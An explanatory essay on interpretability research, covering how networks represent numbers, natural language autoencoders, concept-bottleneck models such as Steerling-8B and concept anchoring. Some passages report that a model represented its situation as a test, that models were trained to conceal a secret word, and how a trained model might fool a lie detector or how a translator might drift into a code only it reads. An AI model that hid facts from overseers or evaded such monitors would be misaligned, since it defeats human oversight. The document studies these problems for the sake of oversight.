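It then scores each possible answer c as cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle for c. The score is highest when c is correct.

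With only one wave, the scores are too close together. The correct answer gets 1 and its neighbours on the clock get cos 30°, about 0.87. The network therefore adds several waves of different frequencies. If a second wave turns five times as fast, an answer one hour off gets cos 150° from it, about −0.87.

| Distance from the correct answer | One wave | Two waves added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 | 2.00 |
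| 1 hour | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 hours | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 hours | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 hours | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead over the next-best answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Few people would think of adding numbers this way, but someone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method, check it and predict which wrong answers will come closest.

The more recent case comes from one of Anthropic's language models. To predict where a line will end in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that count with the width. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that the model places the counts along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating one curve against another. A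 separate direction for every count from 1 to 100 would take up 100 dimensions, while a single direction, with more activity for a higher count, would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

A circle gives a simplified picture of how a rotation can compare two numbers. If each character is 3°, a count of 55 is at 165° and a line width of 60 is at 180°. If the network rotates the count forward by 15°, the two directions coincide exactly when five characters are left. Their similarity is greatest then, which can signal that a seven-letter word won't fit.

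Nobody had a ready concept for either method, so the researchers built one from familiar ideas such as waves, angles and rotations. This counts against the strongest version of the view that people can read only what matches their existing concepts. But both tasks were narrow and the researchers knew the right answers, so they knew the network had to represent numbers somewhere. They would have much less to start from if they were studying how a network judges whether an argument is persuasive.

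### What straight directions miss

Curved representations also cause trouble for tools that treat each feature as a straight direction. Language models place the months of the year in a loop, with January next to December. The midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre of the loop, which doesn't represent any month. When Goodfire's researchers moved the mountain-car model's activity in a straight line from one position to another, the predicted image became garbled along the way, or the car suddenly jumped to a different part of the hill because the line had crossed another part of the curve.

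Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, since each entry in their dictionary is a direction. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from words such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder had divided this curve among 23 entries, and none of their automatic labels mentioned rhyme. The labels included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, the names of parties in legal opinions, and triangles.

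Even children know what rhyme is, but someone who read only the labels would conclude that this part of the model was a jumble. When people fail to find human concepts in a model, the tool may sometimes be the cause.

Curves may not account for most of what sparse autoencoders miss. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added a component that uses combinations of dictionary entries to correct an autoencoder's errors. Training the two together reduced the error in rebuilding a language model's activity by 41%. Claflin wanted to show that networks encode how concepts combine, as when "surprise" means one thing beside "birthday" and another beside "diagnosis". But when he added the component to a finished autoencoder, the component's linear part supplied about 95% of the improvement. He acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might have learned some of this anyway. The study covers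 one layer of one three-billion-parameter model, so it is only a hint that much of the missing structure may be linear.

### Teaching people and models new concepts

If a network has a useful concept that people lack, people might be able to learn it from examples. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched the network's activity for directions that influenced its choice of plan, and kept those that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. They turned these into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, who tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

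Four people are a very small sample, and practice with strange positions might have helped them even without AlphaZero's moves. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn, which removed the ones people were most likely to find too hard. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn some machine concepts, but it doesn't measure what share they can learn. It also doesn't show that the players acquired the same concept as AlphaZero, since a different idea could have led them to the same moves.

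Hewitt and his collaborators doubt that existing human languages can express what advanced models learn, and think people will need new words. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes their method, neologism learning, which adds an invented word to a language model. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, until using it in a request produces the behaviour in a set of examples. The researchers can then ask the model what the word means.

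In an early experiment, the examples were all terse, single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked the model Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". They took this for a failure, then tested it by asking Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and telling it to give "a lack answer". Gemma replied with a few clipped words naming the ingredients. Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terseness. The word also worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms, because they work for models but look wrong to people.

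The models could also write longer descriptions. After learning a word from examples of incorrect answers, Gemma described the answers the word stood for as "like a digital shrug". A person can understand this description, although it fits lazy answers better than incorrect ones.

Neologism learning lets people control a pattern in a model's answers without understanding it. Someone could use the new word to produce or suppress terse answers without knowing how "lack" relates to them. The experiments also began with patterns that people had chosen and could already describe. To learn a concept that originated in a model, people would first have to find examples of it.

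### Translating activity into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal activity directly in text, without a search for examples. They have become central to how Anthropic inspects its models. Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team now favours work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Translating activity into text is proving tractable, unlike the complete decomposition the team once aimed for, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind. He adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

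The change came partly because investigators increasingly have to explain why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time. Ordinary words such as "test", "rule" and "hide" already describe much of what they want to know, so a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English suits the work well.

The translations can be specific enough to act on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a case in which Claude was writing a rhyming couplet and the description of its activity mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude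 Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

Translation can also bring out information that a model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, when a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. It was given either the text or descriptions of its own activity at four to eight points in the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases by translating the difference between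 each model's activity and the original model's.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training behind these translations rewards the wrong thing. It rewards a description when the second copy of the model can accurately rebuild the original activity from it, because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is true. But a description can identify an activity without explaining it. Suppose the animal network has a state that responds to fingers, and the translator always describes that state, and nothing else, as "a fish". The second copy can then rebuild the state perfectly from a false description.

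Šekrst and Geld apply the disjunction problem to the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test. Anthropic's researchers checked this finding by making prompts more realistic and by changing the model's internal activity directly, and the results changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld argue that these checks show that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested, because a state that responded to artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The difference matters in practice because an auditor who made the prompts look natural would remove a state that responded to artificiality but might leave a belief about being tested in place.

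The translator is itself a language model, so it can also add its own conclusions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations drew on the translator's processing rather than that of the model under study. If this happened with the bloggers, the translator may have inferred their ages from clues that the model under study had never combined.

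### A concept without a word

All the successes so far involve things English can already name, such as a rabbit, an age group or a secret word. A concept without a name would probably be harder to find, for several reasons.

Some tools can describe a model's activity only in single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens, which lists the words that the activity favours by estimating how a small change in it would affect the model's later output. Their improved version groups similar activity, discards the groups that give poor results and filters out words that seem spurious. This makes the lists more useful, but such a filter might also discard a word like "lack", which looks spurious but isn't. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this approach to names made of several tokens, the fragments of text that language models process,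 but it still works by ranking existing names.

A natural language autoencoder is less restricted because it writes phrases. English has no word for the ratio of ear spacing to muzzle length, but the phrase describes it exactly. So a translation can reveal a concept that has no word, if people can build the concept from familiar parts. The Fourier method for addition could be described this way. A concept that depended on 500 small clues at once probably couldn't, because each translation has only four or five short fragments.

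The training also pushes the translator toward familiar phrases that are roughly right over awkward ones that are exact. Before the main training, the translator learns to imitate summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty then keeps its style close to these summaries. Without such measures, it could drift into a code that only the second copy could decode.

Some information is also lost. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activity captured about 60–80% of the variation in the original. The missing 20–40% may be mostly unimportant detail, but it would probably also include anything the translator couldn't put into words. We can't tell which from the score, because it compares lists of numbers rather than meanings.

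Naming a concept also doesn't explain how a model uses it. A translator might correctly describe some activity as "close to the end of the line" without mentioning the curves or the rotation. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that the researchers could not have discovered those curves by asking Claude about them and had to study the activity itself.

Researchers could test a description of an unfamiliar concept by giving it to people who have never seen the activity and asking them to predict which new photographs or passages will produce that activity. If they predict well, they have learned something about the concept from the description, whether or not the concept has a name. A description that worked like "lack" would fail with people, even though it might pass every test that used only models as readers.

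## Does a built-in skeleton carry the model's reasoning, and what does it cost?

Tools that translate a network's activity into words must name parts that training has already formed. Designers can instead choose the names first and train the network to use them. The best-known method is a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces the model's computation through units assigned to named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for classification networks.

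### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck splits a network into two stages. The first turns the input x into a list of concept scores, c = φ(x). The second turns the scores into an answer, y = ψ(c). In the 2020 design, the second stage took a weighted sum of the scores. It did not receive the input, so all its information about the input had to come from the scores.

Suppose the designers of the animal network choose the concepts "trunk", "large ears" and "whiskers", each with a score between 0 and 1. After training, the second stage uses these rules:

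elephant = 3 × trunk + 1 × large ears
cat = 3 × whiskers

In one photograph, a branch hides most of an elephant's trunk, and the dry grass in front of its face looks like whiskers.

| | Trunk | Large ears | Whiskers | Elephant | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's scores | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| After a person corrects "trunk" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The network answers "cat". Someone who reads the scores can see that the "trunk" score is too low and set it to 1, which changes the answer to "elephant" without retraining.

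Training requires labels for both the concepts and the animal. It minimises the sum of two errors, L = L_answer + λ·L_concepts, where λ sets the weight of the concept error. For each concept, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For this photograph, the errors are 1.6 for the trunk, 0.1 for the ears and 1.2 for the whiskers, which sum to 2.9. If elephant and cat are the only possible answers, the usual formula converts their totals into a 35% probability of "elephant", so the answer error is about 1.0.

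### When a score means more than its name

Leakage happens when a concept unit carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the network must also tell cats from dogs, but the designers have given it only the concept "fur". Both animals have fur, so the correct label is 1 for both. The first stage could learn to give cats a score of 0.99 and dogs a score of 0.90. The concept error would hardly register the difference, but the second stage could magnify it with the rule

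cat − dog = 100 × (fur − 0.945),

which gives 4.5 for a cat and −4.5 for a dog. An auditor would see a high score for fur in both cases, which is correct, and would not learn how the network tells the animals apart. Correcting a dog's score from 0.90 to 1 would even turn the dog into a cat.

To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the two stages separately and gave the second one the true labels. If "fur" is always exactly 1 for cats and dogs during training, the second stage can't learn that 0.90 means a dog. But it also isn't trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

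In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company Guide Labs trained small language models with true concept labels, then gradually replaced the labels with the model's own scores. Another language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words it favoured. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when the model still received true labels half the time, but it stalled near 2.6 when the true labels were removed completely. The models predicted text equally well in both cases, so their performance didn't reveal that the names had become less accurate. The result shows how easily a unit's meaning can drift from its label, though it doesn't directly measure leakage, since a concept can favour the right words and still carry extra information.

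### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied the method at a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Guide Labs says in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. The link to training data comes from a search for similar passages, and Guide Labs doesn't claim they caused the output.

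Steerling-8B begins as a fairly ordinary transformer, except that it fills in missing tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next one. For each position, the transformer produces a list of numbers h. An ordinary language model would use h directly to score every possible token. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The first part, k, comes from a library of 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a score and a learned direction, and k is the sum of each direction multiplied by its score. The second part, u, works the same way but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at once. The remainder, e, is whatever k and u leave out.

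The score for a token y is then

k·W_y + u·W_y + e·W_y,

where W_y is the token's list of output weights. Because this is a plain sum, the model can report exactly how much each concept added. In one of the company's examples, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For one passage of the reply, the largest contributions come from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

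Training combines four errors. The first is for predicting missing tokens. The second is for the named concepts. These are labelled by passage, not by word, so the model combines its scores for individual tokens into the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage. For a three-token passage with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. The third error trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and the fourth penalises overlap between the two groups.

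### How much passes through the concepts

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the output. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output passes through the skeleton people chose.

The measure also counts contributions by size, regardless of sign. Suppose the named concepts add 4 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts subtract 3.5 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts' combined share is (4 + 3.5)/(4 + 3.5 + 1), or 88%. But their net effect is only 0.5, so the remainder supplies two thirds of the final score of 1.5.

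An earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says that the design removes the direct path from h to the output. But the remainder is defined as h − k − u, so k, u and the remainder would add up to exactly h even if the concepts were meaningless. Training gives the concepts a real role by randomly dropping some of the remainder, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

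The company tried removing the remainder from a model with about a billion parameters. All of the output then passed through concepts, but the model became much worse at predicting text. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Since guessing would give 25%, the model lost almost half its advantage over chance. The remainder may therefore matter a great deal even if it is a small part of the output.

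A more basic limitation is that the concepts come after all the transformer's layers, so the model has done most of its work before it computes them. If it multiplied 17 by 24, the breakdown might include a concept for arithmetic, but it wouldn't show how the model found the answer. Most of the named concepts are topics, which describe what a passage is about rather than the steps that led to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

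A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the model's last step, where changing a concept's score changes the output by a known amount. The objection is much stronger for the earlier layers, which could reach a decision in some unreadable way and then produce whatever concept scores fit it.

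### Attempts to control the model through its concepts

Steering partly tests whether the earlier layers use the concepts. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the activity in these layers and checked whether the model then wrote about the concept. Another language model rated how strongly the concept was present and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2, and the company combined the ratings into one score.

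After the main phase of training, about a third of the concepts still didn't become active in the bottleneck, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. Steering scored 1.02 overall, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such changes to its activity. The company therefore trained it to respond to them, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual words. Together with other improvements in the same phase, this raised the steering score to 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved in the earlier version. Giving the concepts a place at the output wasn't enough to make the earlier layers use them, but the model could learn to respond to them with further training.

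Independent tests appear to be scarce. The most direct one, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its medical mistakes. Of the 400 patient cases the model was given, 144 involved a hazard that needed attention, and it recognised 51 of these hazards. For the cases written by doctors, the researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard and compared the results with those from changing random concepts.

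| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones. This makes it less likely that people can correct the model by adjusting a few well-named scores, as in the elephant example.

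The experiment by Basu and colleagues is weaker evidence about whether the concepts matter to the model, because Steerling-8B could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases but also 30% of the harmless ones. If the model doesn't know which cases are dangerous, no concept score can bring that knowledge out. Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01, and concluded that the concepts contribute very little. But the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27, as expected for a model that uses at most 32 at a time.

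The same study tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Adding a direction computed from the difference between cases the model had caught and cases it had missed worked best. At high strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. A direction that nobody had built in was therefore more useful here than the named concepts were in Steerling-8B, although the two models differ in many ways and the study had no random comparison at that strength.

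### The cost in capability

The fairest way to measure how much a skeleton hurts performance is to train similar models with and without one. Guide Labs did this with small models of two types, at several sizes, and measured how quickly their errors fell as computing power increased. It concludes that building in concepts imposes a small penalty that stays fixed with scale.

The results do suggest that adding concepts doesn't hurt performance more as models grow. In both types of model, error fell slightly faster with computing power when the model had concepts. Guide Labs doesn't consider this a real advantage, because the concept library takes up a much larger share of the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so part of the apparent improvement comes from that share shrinking. The share would fall below 1% in the largest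 models if the library stayed the same size, but Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions of concepts.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 57.8% for six other open models of about the same size. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so this is a respectable result. The gap was larger on some tests, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Steerling-8B scored 46.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 65.4%. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much the built-in concepts affected the scores.

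Some of the performance loss may come from choices that made the concepts easier to use. Guide Labs trained the model to fill in missing tokens partly because this makes it easier to measure each input word's influence. Late in training, the company hid so many tokens that the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter. In a short follow-up experiment, hiding fewer tokens raised the score from 30% to 42%, while still hiding most of them lowered it to 28%. Guide Labs fixed the problem, but a more conventional model wouldn't have had it.

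Guide Labs also reports that larger models are more readable. They recognised the named concepts more accurately, kept them more separate from unnamed ones and sent more of their output through concepts. The words each concept made more likely also matched its name better. The company used the small models to predict these measures for Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them. The concepts' share of the output was 0.876, compared with a predicted 0.919, and the match between words and names was 3.77 out of 5, compared with a predicted 3.87.

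These trends are encouraging, although the results for individual models were noisy. They show that the concept layer did its assigned job better in larger models, but not that people could predict those models' behaviour more accurately, which would make them more inspectable. The part of the model before the concept layer is also bigger in larger models, and none of the four measures tests whether anyone can read it.

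### Fixing a few concepts in place

Designers may need to know where only a few concepts are represented, such as those they want to monitor or remove. Anchoring ties a chosen concept to a particular direction during training, while the network learns its own representation of everything else.

The experiments so far use colours. In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a small autoencoder stored each colour as four numbers. Training pulled red towards a fixed point, although even pure red received the label "red" only about half the time. Training also encouraged bright colours to lie on a plane. The other colours formed a colour wheel around red, although nobody had specified their positions.

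Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested whether this makes a concept easier to remove. They trained 60 networks for each experiment and assigned red to the first axis. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labeled red. For those examples, they added the penalty 1 − z·v, where z is the network's activity, scaled to length 1, and v is the direction reserved for red. The penalty is 0 when z and v point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

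To suppress red temporarily, they subtracted the part of the activity that pointed along the red axis. A reddish colour stored as (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), for example, becomes (0, 0.6, 0, 0). To remove red permanently, they set every weight leading into or out of that axis to zero. The table gives the increase in reconstruction error for the best network of each kind. Replacing red with a random colour would give an error of about 0.33.

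| Colour | Red suppressed | Red's axis deleted | Axis deleted after keeping other colours off it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting the axis reserved for red destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. This is leakage, since the axis also carried cyan, probably because cyan is the opposite of red and lay at the other end. Pushing all colours away from the axis during training, while still pulling the labelled reds towards it, solved the problem, but the result was less reliable than suppression and varied more between networks.

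The most promising part of these results is how few labels were needed. The designers supplied a place for the concept of red and a few noisy examples, and the model learned the concept through training, without a definition of red or a complete list of colours. Evolution may similarly give a gosling a place for "mother" and leave it to learn who she is.

But colours are an unusually easy case. A colour consists of three numbers, and these networks had only four or five dimensions to store it in, which left little room for a second copy of red. A language model has thousands of dimensions and could learn "deception" both in the reserved place and elsewhere, as we would expect from Byrnes's argument about people and solar cells. Fraser and Wielopolski are similarly concerned that a transformer might bypass the anchor through its residual connections. They hadn't tested the method on transformers,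 and they didn't know how many concepts designers could anchor before performance suffered.

### Choosing concepts for a new subject

Guide Labs built its skeleton from 33,732 concepts, too many to write by hand, so it relied mainly on a language model to create them. The model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, and the language model rated the clusters, named the good ones and helped merge duplicates. Another network then used the finished set of concepts to label all the training text.

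The company checked some of the names with people. Nine participants tried to name what the most characteristic words of each of 100 concepts had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a second test of 34 concepts, people rated the language model's names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50. The names are therefore reasonable summaries of the words, but these tests don't show that the corresponding units in Steerling-8B carry only what the names describe.

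About 38% of the library's concepts belong to science and 8% to medicine, roughly in line with the training text. Separate short lists cover tone, references to groups of people and matters relevant to alignment. The alignment list has only eight labels. Because the library was complete before training began, it can't include a concept that nobody had written about by then, and it may divide a new subject into categories that suit an old one.

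The unnamed concepts are meant to fill this gap. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes several that the model formed without labels. One responds to British spellings, another groups words for "you" in six languages, and others cover spelled-out numbers, typing errors and broken text encoding. These are good examples of learned structure that people can recognise. As with the weight-sparse transformers, the designers restricted the form of the parts without specifying their content.

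It is harder to say how many of the 100,000 are readable. The company calculated a coherence score from the model's own numbers, and most named concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45, while most unnamed ones scored around 0.20 to 0.30. A language model rated the two groups as about equally clear, but it based its ratings on each concept's label and the words most associated with it. This method suits a concept like British spelling, which has characteristic words, but it would probably miss one that has no word, such as the ratio of ear spacing to muzzle length. The concepts people most need help with in a new subject may be of this second kind.

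Goodfire's plan for intentional design takes a middle course. Designers would use interpretability tools during training to see what the model was about to learn from each example, and then choose which lessons to keep, instead of listing concepts in advance. The company rejects building in human preconceptions and considers its approach compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because the approach uses more computation to guide learning.

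In its main illustration, a model trains on text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training would make it better at arithmetic and more likely to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, the researchers start with the gradient, which describes how training would change the model's activity. They measure how far the gradient points along the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature and multiply the result by the feature's activity. If the two numbers are 0.4 and 0.5 for an arithmetic feature, its share of the lesson is 0.2. If they are 0.6 and 0.9 for a pirate feature, its share is 0.54. Someone who wanted only the arithmetic could then ask to leave out the rest.

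Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because if the examples still reward talking like a pirate, the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this by not working against what the training rewards. To reduce a model's false statements, for example, its researchers trained a detector for them and used it to reward the model. They ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model so that the model being trained couldn't learn to fool it by changing its own activity. The company reports that false statements became less common and the detector still worked on the trained model.

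This is early evidence from a company with an interest in the method, and Goodfire says its current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours. The meaning of a feature can also change as training continues, so its label may become out of date. If developers use a tool to shape a model, that tool may no longer be a fair test of the result. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing, which would help only if the two sets didn't miss the same problems.

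For a new subject, intentional design would let people wait until the model had begun to form its own features before choosing which to keep, including useful ones that nobody had anticipated. But they would have to understand a feature well enough to judge whether the model should learn it. That could be difficult if a sparse autoencoder presented the feature as many unrelated entries, as it did with rhyme (23 entries).
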